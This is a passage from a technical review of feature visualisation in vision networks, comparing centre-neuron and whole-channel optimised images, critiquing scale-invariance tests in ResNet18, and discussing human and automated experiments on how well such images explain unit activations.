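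The missing label matters more when researchers use a picture as a stimulus. In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan downloaded Microscope images for a smaller CLIP model and fed them back into the network to measure how much of each final unit's input came through a skip connection and how much from the last block of convolutions. For about 86% of channels, the skip connection supplied more than 90% of the input.

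Such a share depends on where one measures it. Suppose the skip connection contributes 4 at the centre of a seven-position map and nothing elsewhere, while the convolutions contribute 1 at every position. The skip connection then contributes 80% of the centre neuron's activation but only 36% of the channel total.

The share of a unit's activation that a pathway supplies also depends on what the picture contains. One unit responds both to the word "you" and to bloody wounds, and most of its visualisations show the word. Hough and colleagues calculated that the pathway carrying the word supplied 99.66% of the unit's activation, but an image of a wound might have given a very different figure. They doubted the method's reliability themselves and proposed repeating it with the 100 photographs that activate each unit most.

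## Measuring scale invariance in ResNet18 with centre-neuron images

Researchers can show an optimised image to other neurons and measure their responses. Hough and colleagues did this with downloaded images. In the 2024 study of ResNet18 discussed earlier for its jitter settings, Longon made images specifically to find out how a network recognises the same thing at different sizes. In 2025, Longon repeated the work with simpler tests and added an experiment on the network's accuracy.

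### A small feature plus a large one

ResNet18's eight blocks are numbered 1.0 to 4.1, and each adds its input to the output of its two convolutions before applying ReLU. For an image X, write In(X) for the centre neuron's activation in one channel of the block's input, Pre(X) for its activation in the same channel after the convolutions but before the sum, and Post(X) for the output. Then

Post(X) = ReLU(In(X) + Pre(X)).

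Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 halve the width of the grid and double the number of channels, so their input goes through a small, separate convolution before the sum. For these blocks, In refers to the output of that convolution.

Longon hypothesises that some channels hold the same feature at two sizes, a smaller version in the input (In) and a larger one in the pre-sum layer (Pre). Post would then respond to either. This is plausible because receptive fields grow with depth, so Pre takes input from a wider region than In. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found many features of InceptionV1 repeated at several sizes, usually in different layers. Circle detectors, for example, are small in early layers and large in later ones. ResNet18, unlike InceptionV1, has sums that join a layer to an earlier one, so it was a new place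 to look for features repeated at different sizes.

### The two tests

Let X_In be the image optimised for the centre neuron of the input channel, and X_Pre the one for the pre-sum channel. Let S(X) be the image enlarged to twice its size, by cropping the central 112 × 112 pixels and stretching them back to 224 × 224. In the 2025 paper, a channel counts as scale invariant if it passes both of these tests:

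ReLU(Pre(X_In)) < Pre(S(X_In))

2/3 < Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre) < 3/2

The enlargement test checks that enlarging the input's feature excites the pre-sum neuron more. The ReLU on the left excludes cases where enlarging only makes a negative activation less negative, say from −5 to −1. The ratio test checks that the output responds about equally to both images.

Extending the nine-pixel example shows how the tests work. As before, In uses the filter (−1, 2, −1). Pre uses a version three times as wide, with three weights of −1/3, three of 2/3 and three of −1/3. The enlargement here is threefold so that the pixels divide evenly.

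| Image shown | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-neuron image for In: 0 0 0 − + − 0 0 0 | 4 | −2/3 | 10/3 |
| The same, enlarged: − − − + + + − − − | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel image for In: − + − + − + − + − | −4 | 4/3 | 0 |
| The same, enlarged: + + + − − − + + + | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The enlarged centre-neuron image is also the best image for Pre. The channel passes the enlargement test because 4 is more than 0, and it passes the ratio test because 10/3 divided by 4 is about 0.83. With the channel image instead, the same channel fails both tests because a dark gap between two copies happens to fall on the centre.

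Real channels can also pass too easily. The enlargement test sets no minimum, so a rise from 0 to 0.01 is enough. The ratio test doesn't compare the two responses with the output neuron's response to its own optimised image, so a neuron that reaches 1 for both images but 10 for its own would pass. Two unrelated features can also satisfy the ratio test, so only the enlargement test links the two images to one feature. Showing the pre-sum neuron enlarged images from other, randomly chosen input channels would provide a useful baseline. If many of those pairs also passed, the test would mostly be detecting a general preference for coarser patterns in the later layer.

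### Why the measurements use a single neuron

The 2024 paper uses centre-neuron images for every analysis and includes the channel images "for visualization purposes only", without explaining the choice. The only related explanation in either paper is that Longon reduced jitter in some blocks to get accurate activations from the centre neuron. The other reasons below are inferences from the design.

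The residual sum is exact at a single position. In, Pre and Post share a grid, so their centre activations satisfy the equation above for any image, and we can see how much each part contributes. The equation doesn't hold for channel averages after ReLU. If the sums at two positions are 2 and −2, the mean after ReLU is 1, but the ReLU of the mean is 0.

A centre crop also enlarges a central feature without moving it. Lucent's default centre neuron is half a stride off the middle of an even grid, but ResNet18's uneven padding shifts the receptive fields almost as far in the other direction, so in blocks 1.1 to 3.1 the neuron's field is centred within a pixel of the middle of the image. In blocks 4.0 and 4.1 the grid is 7 × 7 and the field is centred about 16 pixels above and to the left of the middle, so enlarging would move the feature another 16 pixels, half the distance between neurons.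 A channel image has copies of the feature all over the frame. Enlarging it pushes most of them out of view and changes which part of the pattern lies over the centre.

In a related study, *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) examined which changes to an image a unit tolerates, including shifts. They point out that an image optimised for the whole feature map is shift-invariant by construction, so it can't reveal whether an individual unit tolerates shifts. They therefore optimised single units, on images exactly as large as the receptive field.

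They also measured how much activation is lost when an image must excite a unit at every position. For each unit, they made an image twice as wide as its receptive field and maximised the average activation over all crops, which is close to the channel objective. For some units in VGG-19, which responded to textures, the crops excited the unit about as strongly as images made for it alone. Activation dropped substantially for other units, which responded to shapes. One of these preferred a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but its large image looked like a field of oriented edges.

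In the early layers of ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues found hardly any units whose crops resembled the images made for the unit alone. ResNet18 is much like ResNet-50, so its channel images are probably especially poor substitutes for centre-neuron images.

### Getting a gradient at the output

Post comes after a ReLU, so if the sum is negative for the starting noise, the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Longon avoided this by adding an identity layer, which passes on its input unchanged, directly after the sum so that the optimiser could use the value before ReLU. ReLU doesn't change positive values, so if the maximised sum is positive, the same image also maximises Post.

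The measurements exclude block 1.0 because its input comes from max-pooling and frequent zero gradients made images for it hard to obtain. Lucid's *Failure Modes* page describes a different problem with max-pooling. Visualising right after it often pulls features into clumps, which makes the picture hard to understand.

Other methods also avoid a zero gradient. The PyTorch library visual uses one from Lucid for the first 16 steps. If a ReLU layer would block the gradient completely for an image, the method lets it through at the inactive neurons, except where it would push them even lower. The remaining steps use the ordinary ReLU, so most of the run follows the true gradient. Linse and colleagues propose altered slopes that stay in place throughout the run. At a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, their image for the class "poncho" contained animal faces, so too strong a correction can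 change the subject of the image. An identity layer is less risky because it keeps the gradient of the sum exact, but it doesn't prevent ReLUs deeper inside the network from blocking the gradient.

### Counts, and a check with photographs

Longon tested all 1,856 channels in the seven remaining blocks. 77 channels passed, and none of these were in blocks 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1. The last column of the table gives the result of a stricter check from 2024.

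| Block | Channels | Passed both tests, 2025 | Share | Passed with optimised images and photographs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18% | 9 |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18% | 9 |

The 2024 paper had a third test, which ran the enlargement test in reverse:

ReLU(In(X_Pre)) < In(S⁻¹(X_Pre)).

Here S⁻¹ shrinks the image to 112 × 112 pixels and fills the rest of the frame with mirror reflections of it. Longon acknowledges that this isn't a true inverse of S. In block 3.1 the input neuron's 147-pixel receptive field extends about 17 pixels into the reflections on each side, so the neuron may respond partly to them. The 2025 paper dropped this test.

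For the check with photographs, Longon replaced each optimised image with the nine ImageNet validation photographs that most activated the same centre neuron, and averaged their activations. Twenty-three channels passed all three tests with both optimised images and photographs. They include channels 113 and 178 of block 3.1, whose images show oriented cylinders, thin in the input and thick in the pre-sum layer. These are among the most visually convincing examples. Longon found the channels in block 1.1 less obvious.

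The photographs make the result depend less on the quirks of optimised images, but they were selected using the same centre neurons. Most channels that passed in 2025 are not on the 2024 list, partly because of the additional test.

Results for block 2.0 varied between runs. Four of its channels passed all three tests in 2024. The two tests used in 2025 were among those three, so all four channels should have passed again if the images were identical, but only two channels did. Longon warns that results may vary because the optimisation is random. Several runs per neuron would give each channel a pass rate, which would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

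Random restarts may still understate the problem. Cadena and colleagues optimised batches of images for high activation while pushing the two most similar images apart. In one layer of VGG-19, they could make the images two to a hundred times more different, by their measure, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. X_In may be one of many images that excite its neuron almost equally, and the neuron might respond differently to enlarging another of them.

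Some independent evidence suggests that ratios measured with these images reflect how the network works. In 2024 Longon also used Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre) to place channels on a spectrum. A high ratio means that the input's feature passes through the block largely intact, and a low one means that the convolutions overwrite it. If so, channels with high ratios should have weaker convolutions. Their convolution weights were significantly smaller in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, and Longon measured those weights without using any images.

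The spectrum also helps explain the empty blocks. Every channel in block 4.1 had a ratio below 0.25, so none could pass the ratio test. But even without that test, blocks 4.0 and 4.1 had only a few candidates. Longon suggests that a neuron whose receptive field is about as large as the image may have little room for its feature to vary in size. Block 3.0 had more candidates without the ratio test, though still far fewer than the neighbouring blocks.

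### Disabling the channels

If these channels help the network recognise things at different sizes, disabling them should reduce accuracy more when objects are enlarged. Longon tested this on blocks 2.1 and 3.1 by disabling every channel that had passed and measuring how often the network's top answer was correct on the ImageNet validation photographs. To enlarge the objects, Longon cropped 10% to 50% off the photographs' 256-pixel width and resized the rest, so the largest enlargement was twofold.

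For comparison, Longon disabled the same number of randomly chosen channels that had failed the tests, in ten trials per block. The reported figure is the average ratio of the two accuracies:

R = (1/10) · Σ_i (accuracy without the passing channels) / (accuracy without random set i).

If the passing channels matter more for enlarged objects, R should be lower for enlarged photographs than for ordinary ones. It was lower at every enlargement in both blocks. Longon describes the effect as small but consistent.

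The passing channels might be more useful for recognition in general. To control for this in block 2.1, Longon kept only random sets that did more damage to accuracy on ordinary photographs than the passing channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the passing channels did.

This control introduces its own bias, because a set chosen for being unusually harmful on ordinary photographs will probably be somewhat less unusual on enlarged ones. R would then fall even if the passing channels had nothing to do with size. The bias is small if a set's damage on ordinary photographs closely predicts its damage on enlarged ones, but the paper doesn't report whether it does. Adding unscreened random sets would help show how large the bias is.

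Another problem in block 3.1 is that R, being a ratio, can fall even when the gap between the two accuracies stays the same. Suppose that disabling the passing channels always lowers accuracy by one percentage point more than disabling a random set. With accuracies of 59% and 60%, R is 0.983. If enlargement lowers the accuracies to 29% and 30%, R drops to 0.967. In block 2.1 the random sets did more damage on ordinary photographs, so the same effect would raise R there, which makes the block 2.1 result the stronger of the two in this respect.

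The method of disabling a channel also relies on the centre neuron. Longon averaged the centre neuron's activation over all the validation photographs and set every position in the channel to that average. The tests selected channels by their response at one position, and the experiment disabled them at all 784 positions in block 2.1, or 196 in block 3.1. This assumes that the centre represents the other positions, but padding and stride can make that untrue.

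Photographs add to the problem because their subjects tend to be near the middle. If a channel's average activation is 2 at the centre but 1 near the edges, setting it to 2 everywhere doubles its usual signal at the edges instead of neutralising it. The random channels were treated the same way, so the comparison cancels this effect unless the passing channels respond more unevenly across the image than the others. Using a separate average for each position would avoid assuming that the average is the same everywhere.

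### What would make the case stronger

Longon calls the findings tentative. The 2024 paper says the tests are certainly insufficient and probably let through false positives. The 2025 paper calls for a wider range of natural images. It also notes that disabling the channels had only a small effect, so other mechanisms may also contribute, and proposes training matched networks with and without the residual sum to see how much of the tolerance to size depends on it.

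Longon considers analysing the weights more definitive. If a channel represents the same feature at two sizes, the connections that build the large version should resemble those that build the small one. Olah and colleagues found such a match in InceptionV1, where the weights that combine small curves into a small circle follow the same pattern as weights in later layers that combine large curves into a large circle. Weight analysis needs no optimised stimulus, so it would not depend on the choice of objective or starting noise.

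Enlarging an image tests only a change that the researcher has thought of, so it would also help to search for other changes that the output neuron tolerates. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) start from an optimised image and look for images that differ from it as much as possible at a chosen layer while keeping the target unit's activation nearly the same. In ResNet50, the images found this way differed more from the original in pixel values than images made by scaling and similar preset changes, yet preserved the response better. The changes mostly affected brightness and contrast when the search compared pixels, texture when it compared a middle layer, and pose when it compared a late one.

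For 77 class outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet50, a search that compares pixels found images that lowered the activation by 34% on average, about the largest drop that Longon's lower limit of 2/3 allows. Running the same search on one of Longon's output neurons could show whether the neuron specifically tolerates changes in size or responds to a broad range of images that happens to include both versions of the feature.

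## Experiments with people who predict a channel's response

Researchers often show optimised images to people to explain what a channel detects. A good explanation should let a person predict which photographs will excite the channel, and several experiments have measured how often people predict correctly. The experiments that compared synthetic images with photographs all used the channel objective, so we can't assume that centre-neuron images would score the same.

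### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on a network's intermediate layers. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and one that strongly suppresses it. They had to pick the exciting one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. In the main version, the pair appeared beside nine reference images that excite the channel and nine that suppress it. The references were synthetic images in some trials and photographs in others, and a third set of trials had none.

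The researchers made the synthetic images with Lucid, using the settings and the diversity term of *Feature Visualization*. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the mean of the channel's map before ReLU, the same quantity that the synthetic images maximise. The exciting photograph in each pair came from ranks 91 to 110, and the suppressing one came from the bottom 20.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks predicted the responses of 45 channels from nine layers. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs and close to half the time with no references. When they were right, they were highly confident much more often with photographs than with synthetic references, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

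A second experiment tested 80 channels on 23 people, 13 of whom had no background in the field. It also varied the number of references.

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine exciting and nine suppressing, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine exciting and nine suppressing, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One exciting image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

The score for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. Experts and lay people did about equally well in the second experiment, so the drop may come from the choice of channels. Whatever the cause, the 82% for synthetic images is less stable than the 92% for photographs. The last row is closest to what readers of a typical article see, since many articles show one optimised picture per channel.

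Borowski and colleagues included nine channels hand-picked for interpretability, and people did only slightly better on these than on the others. This result bears on critics' suspicion that published visualisations look clear because researchers pick the clearest ones.

Weak activation doesn't explain the lower scores either. The synthetic images excited their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs, so the network may not process the two in the same way. When the researchers stopped the optimisation at the photographs' level of activation, the images showed hardly any meaningful features.

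One channel in layer 3a distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes. The reference photographs made this clear, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. Averaging before ReLU can't be the whole explanation, even though the earlier algebra showed that it can hide a filter's layout, because the researchers ranked the photographs by the same average and their lines still shared a direction. They suspect the diversity term and settings that nobody had tuned for that layer.

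### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Supporters of optimised images could answer that photographs do better in this test because features are correlated. If a channel detects beaks, a person who thinks it detects birds will still pick the right photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict the result of an intervention.

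The experiment used photographs that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1. Each photograph had two copies, both with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered, about 16% of the picture. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the channel's mean activation most, and in the other, it was where the mean stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a bird's beak matters to the channel should choose the copy with the beak visible.

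Each of the five conditions had fifty crowd workers, who each answered 18 main trials. Workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, again made with the channel objective, and 60% of the time without references. They were right between 66% and 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most exciting patch. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

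Simple rules that use no information about the channel did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region. The reference images therefore added about four percentage points to what a person could score by guessing that networks respond to prominent objects. The experiment found no sign that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, although that is the main reason for preferring them.

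### Harder photographs and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, with at least 63 crowd workers for each network and type of reference. They defined a convolutional unit as a whole channel and used the mean of its map for both the synthetic images and the photographs. They also adjusted the optimisation for each unit until its synthetic images excited it at least as much as any photograph in the dataset.

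With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried them. The researchers left out the vision transformers because they had no visualisation method they trusted for them. With synthetic images, people scored significantly higher on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary version, but they still did much better with photographs. No newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

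The researchers then made the test harder for ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. They kept the references the same but drew the exciting photograph from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Such a photograph still excites the channel more than 99% of others do. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. This considerably limits the earlier results, because a channel image may help people recognise the photographs that excite the channel most but give them almost no help with those that excite it less extremely, though still strongly.

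### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the same test. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the exciting and suppressing photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references. A separate network, DreamSim, rates how similar two images look to people, and s(q, E) is the average similarity of photograph q to the images in set E. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

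p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted α, the only free parameter, to a small share of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the scores to pick 42 units predicted to be easy and 42 predicted to be hard in each of two networks, and people then found the predicted-easy units easier than the predicted-hard ones.

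Of the 835 networks scored with this method, InceptionV1 ranked as the most interpretable. In this larger comparison, more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the 2023 study had found no benefit from better classification. Most of this work used photographs as references. In a smaller check with synthetic images, the automated scores ranked networks much as people did.

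DreamSim predicts human scores almost as well as the noise allows, although it only compares how images look and has no access to the unit. People may therefore be matching colours and textures without working out what the unit detects. An untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, apparently because its units respond strongly to colour. So a high score can mean that a unit responds to something easy to see, even if the network has learned nothing.

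### What ranking by the map average does

All these convolutional tests ranked photographs by the mean of the map, and this choice affects which photographs count as correct answers. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, a channel has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. The table compares three made-up photographs, two of which contain an object away from the centre.

| Activations in the map | Mean | Maximum | Centre neuron |
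|---|---|---|---|
| Object: 20 at four positions, 0 elsewhere | 0.41 | 20 | 0 |
| Texture: 1 at every position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Object on a suppressing background: 20 at four positions, −0.5 elsewhere | −0.08 | 20 | −0.5 |

Ranking by the mean puts the weak texture first. An object covering four positions would have to excite them 49 times as strongly as the texture does to reach the same mean. If the mean is taken before ReLU, a background that slightly suppresses the channel can even place a photograph with a clear object below one whose map is zero everywhere. A test built this way rewards people for recognising widespread texture and is a poor measure of whether they could recognise one localised object. Ranking by the centre neuron instead would miss objects that lie elsewhere.

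Layout matters even less. Half the channels that Borowski and colleagues sampled at random came from branches that end in a filter three or five positions wide. For these channels, as in the earlier example of the eye and the nose, the mean before ReLU does not depend on the last filter's arrangement except at the borders, so learning that arrangement from a centre-neuron image would not help someone on these trials. Arrangements that earlier layers detect still affect the answer.

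The average also makes some occlusion questions nearly unanswerable. If a texture excites the channel evenly, a square that covers 16% of the picture removes about 16% of the activation wherever it goes, so neither copy is clearly right. But if one small object supplies all the activation, a well-placed square can remove nearly all of it. Consistent with this, Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The low scores may therefore partly reflect photographs of even textures. However, participants in every condition faced the same questions, so this doesn't account for how the synthetic images performed relative to the other conditions.

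Some evidence suggests that widespread activation isn't what makes channels easy to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) measured how sharply each unit's activation varied across the map and found little relation to human scores, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. But they averaged this measure over the whole validation set, while participants saw photographs selected by the unit's mean activation across the map. A unit that responds to small objects in most photographs could still have textures at the top of its ranking.

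### Pointing and describing

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-photograph test. They replaced the exciting references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could reject the photograph that resembled the suppressing references. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores of 83% and 80% puts the transformer ahead. Part of the 82% for channel images may likewise come from the suppressing images, which some of Borowski's participants said were important to their decisions.

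The new study replaced the choice with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers scored clicks against a heat map of the feature's activity, and descriptions by how well they matched the photographs and one another. The features came from sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. These large general-purpose models did worse than an ordinary classifier of the same size. On a scale where chance is 50, the classifier scored 86 on the clicking task, DINOv3 and CLIP about 80, and DINOv2 71.

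Pointing to where a feature is active requires the spatial information that averaging over the map discards. Across the six models, features that were active in small regions were easier to locate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and also easier to describe. The weak correlations from 2023 don't necessarily contradict this, because they were calculated across units within each network, on a task where location didn't matter. The newer correlation is based on averages for only six models, so a single unusual model could change it considerably.

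Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and nine heat maps together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed. In the pointing task, they may have relied mostly on the heat maps. The study does show that people can feel they understand a feature when they don't. Participants gave DINOv2 the highest confidence ratings but scored lowest on it in the pointing task.

This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask for ratings. In a blinded pilot, Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models describe sets of four synthetic images for each of 100 features and rate them for clarity. All the raters found the images from the diffusion method clearer than those from MACO and one other method, but they did not have to use the images to predict anything.

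### Forming hypotheses

These scores may not trouble a researcher who uses visualisations to get ideas about what a channel might detect, then tests those ideas with other experiments. The case for curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, used visualisation as one of seven kinds of evidence. A forced choice doesn't measure whether a participant formed a hypothesis. Participants can get full marks by matching colours, and they get no credit for a good hypothesis that doesn't separate the two photographs.

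Zimmermann and colleagues argue that their test closely mirrors how researchers use these methods in practice. That seems right when an article prints a picture and names the channel after it, since the name is a prediction about other images. The comparison seems weaker for a long investigation of one channel. Borowski and colleagues warn that their task measures only one kind of usefulness.

Measurements would strengthen the reply. An experiment could give people either synthetic images or photographs and ask each person for a written hypothesis. Someone else would then collect new images that should excite the channel if the hypothesis is true and leave it quiet if it is false, and test the hypothesis against the network's activations. Comparing how many hypotheses pass in each group, and how long people took to reach them, would show whether optimised images help at this stage. The description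 task of Colin and colleagues is similar, but it scores a description by its resemblance to photographs that already excite the feature.

### How to compare centre-neuron and channel images

None of these studies compares centre-neuron images with whole-channel images. Borowski and colleagues listed visualisations centred on a single neuron as future work, and the comparisons from InceptionV1 and ResNet34 described earlier were made by eye. Putting centre-neuron images into the old test would bias it against them, because the correct photograph would still be defined by the map average.

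A fairer experiment would cross two kinds of reference with two rankings of the photographs:

| References | Photographs ranked by the centre neuron | Photographs ranked by the map mean |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-neuron images | Same target | Different target |
| Channel images | Different target | Same target |

Each kind of image will probably help people predict better when the ranking uses the same objective as the image. Cases where the two differ are more informative, because if people predict a single neuron's response as well from channel images as from centre-neuron images, there is little reason to make both. Averaging after ReLU in both the optimisation and the ranking would stop negative activations at some positions from cancelling the response to a clear object.

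A further set of trials should test layout with pairs of pictures that contain the same parts in different arrangements, such as the intact and swapped car photographs proposed earlier. Centre-neuron images should have their clearest advantage over whole-channel images here. In an occlusion task, a participant could do well on a centre neuron just by keeping the middle of the picture visible. Moving the target neuron from trial to trial and marking its position would prevent this.

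The experimenter should also make both kinds of image with the same regularisers and several random starts, using little enough jitter that each centre-neuron image still excites its target when the jitter is off. In early layers, the centre-neuron image is a tiny patch, so the experimenter should enlarge it and show the channel image at the same magnification. The photographs for a single neuron should show only its receptive field. Leaving out the suppressing references would prevent people from answering by elimination.

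Such an experiment would cost about $700 before platform fees. Zimmermann and colleagues, who paid $2.79 per person, calculated that about 84 units with 30 responses each are enough to detect a ten-point difference between networks. Four conditions of that size need 10,080 responses, or 252 people answering 40 trials each. Detecting a five-point difference would require roughly four times as many units, although testing the same channels in every condition would reduce the noise. Researchers could first compute the automated score for all four conditions on thousands of channels to identify those where the two kinds of image give the most different predictions. Its makers have not validated it on centre-neuron images, so people would still have to confirm the result on a random sample of channels.

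## Errors that neither objective removes

Some faults occur with both objectives, because both use the same filter and both produce an extreme image. The image may show only one of the things the filter detects or merge unrelated things, and the network may process it differently from a photograph. Other faults come from the choice of position, and making the other kind of image usually reveals them. Padding and stride can make the centre neuron unrepresentative of its channel, while averaging over the channel can scramble a feature's layout or pack copies so tightly that some neurons are inactive.

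### One peak, one kind of image

Many units respond to several kinds of image, called facets. In CaffeNet, for example, the output for "grocery store" responds to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Each run of activation maximisation produces one picture, which may show one facet or fragments of several.

A small detector shows how a run can miss a facet. Suppose each neuron compares two neighbouring pixels and outputs |x_(i+1) − x_i|, so it responds equally to a step from dark to bright and a step from bright to dark. With pixels between −1 and 1, the neuron has two best images, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which both give 2. If the right-hand pixel starts brighter, ascent brightens it further and darkens the other, and the finished image gives no sign that the opposite step would have worked as well.

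The remedy in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* is to start each run from a different kind of photograph. For a class output, the procedure is:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations each produces in the layer just below the output.
2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, keeping similar photographs close together.
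3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

For "movie theater", the procedure produced images of the rows of seats inside and of the façade by day and by night. For a hidden unit, it uses the 1,000 validation photographs or patches that excite the unit most. If the unit is convolutional, the procedure clusters them by the activations of all channels at one position, so it suits the neuron objective as it is. Units in CaffeNet's first two layers had no noticeable facets, but from the third layer upwards the facets differed more and more.

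Starting the optimisation from a different image doesn't guarantee a different facet. Runs that started from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers still produced a whole pepper, and for one hidden unit, runs that started from a white photocopier and a truck both produced a yellow dog. Ten similar results are therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one facet. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters by hand.

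The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* needs no photographs. For a set of images optimised together, it is

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / (‖vec(G_a)‖ · ‖vec(G_b)‖).

Here G_a is the matrix described earlier, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of channels is active together in image a, and vec flattens it into a vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Ascent then maximises the activations plus C.

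Suppose the layer has one channel for upward steps and one for downward steps. An image whose only edge is an upward step has the list (4, 0, 0, 0), and one whose only edge is a downward step has (0, 0, 0, 4). C is −2 for two images of upward steps and 0 for one image of each kind. Showing both facets can therefore raise the pair's score without reducing activation.

The diversity term produced the images without eyes that changed the interpretation of channel 143 in layer 4a from the top of a dog's head to fur. But the term can also add unrelated details, and the article gives eyes as an example. The images are therefore more useful for removing parts from an interpretation than for adding them. If an image without eyes strongly excites the channel, the channel doesn't need eyes, but eyes that do appear may be there only to make an image different from the others.

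The diversity term can also divide a feature unnaturally. One unit in layer 5a responds to many kinds of ball, and the term doesn't reliably put footballs, golf balls and tennis balls in separate pictures, as a reader might want. Clustering photographs can give more natural groups, though it may tell us less about how the network behaves on other data.

### Several facets in one tiled image

A channel image contains many copies of a feature, so it could in principle show several facets at once. In the step detector's best channel image, black and white pixels alternate, and every neuron reaches an activation of 2. Half the neurons respond to an upward step and half to a downward one.

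But this is also the best channel image for the earlier filter (−1, 2, −1), which detects a bright pixel between two dark ones, so a reader can't tell whether the pattern shows two kinds of step or one kind of bar. Two centre-neuron runs that reached different peaks would resolve the ambiguity, because each would show a single step. The diversity term doesn't help much with the channel images. The detector has only two best channel images, one the negative of the other, and both contain four steps of each kind, so the term can separate the two kinds of step only by lowering the activation.

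If the copies of a feature in a channel image developed independently, the image would act like many random starts. Suppose a start leads to a rarer facet 5% of the time. ResNet34's input has room for 64 separate receptive fields at the third convolution, so the probability that at least one copy would show the rarer facet is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. At the seventh convolution there is room for nine, and the probability falls to 37%. These figures are only a rough guide because real copies share pixels and influence one another, though larger features may leave clearer gaps between copies. Still, the figures suggest that channel images have the most room for facets in early layers, where CaffeNet's units had the least variety.

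In deep layers, each neuron takes input from much of the image, and fragments of different facets can end up side by side within one receptive field. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* proposes this as a reason pictures of class outputs look incoherent. In its experiments, though, ascent that started from a mixture of two photographs from different clusters usually settled on one facet or the other, which shows that blending isn't inevitable.

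A varied channel image is a useful sign that the channel may have several facets, but a poor way to tell them apart. We can test the patterns in the image by cropping each one to the size of the receptive field and showing it to the network by itself. If two different-looking patterns each excite a neuron strongly, they are probably separate facets. If neither does so alone, the neuron may need both.

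### Units that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated things, rather than to facets of one idea such as different balls. For unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, optimisation with the diversity term produced cats, foxes and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* concludes from such examples that single units may not be the right pieces for understanding a network.

The boundary between the two cases isn't always clear. The visualisation of one unit in a fully connected layer of CaffeNet looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included both, but also whales and sharks, so it may detect something underwater. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes two further methods that trace which pixels caused the response, but neither settled the question. An odd mixture in an image can be a sign that the unit responds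 to a broader concept the reader hasn't thought of.

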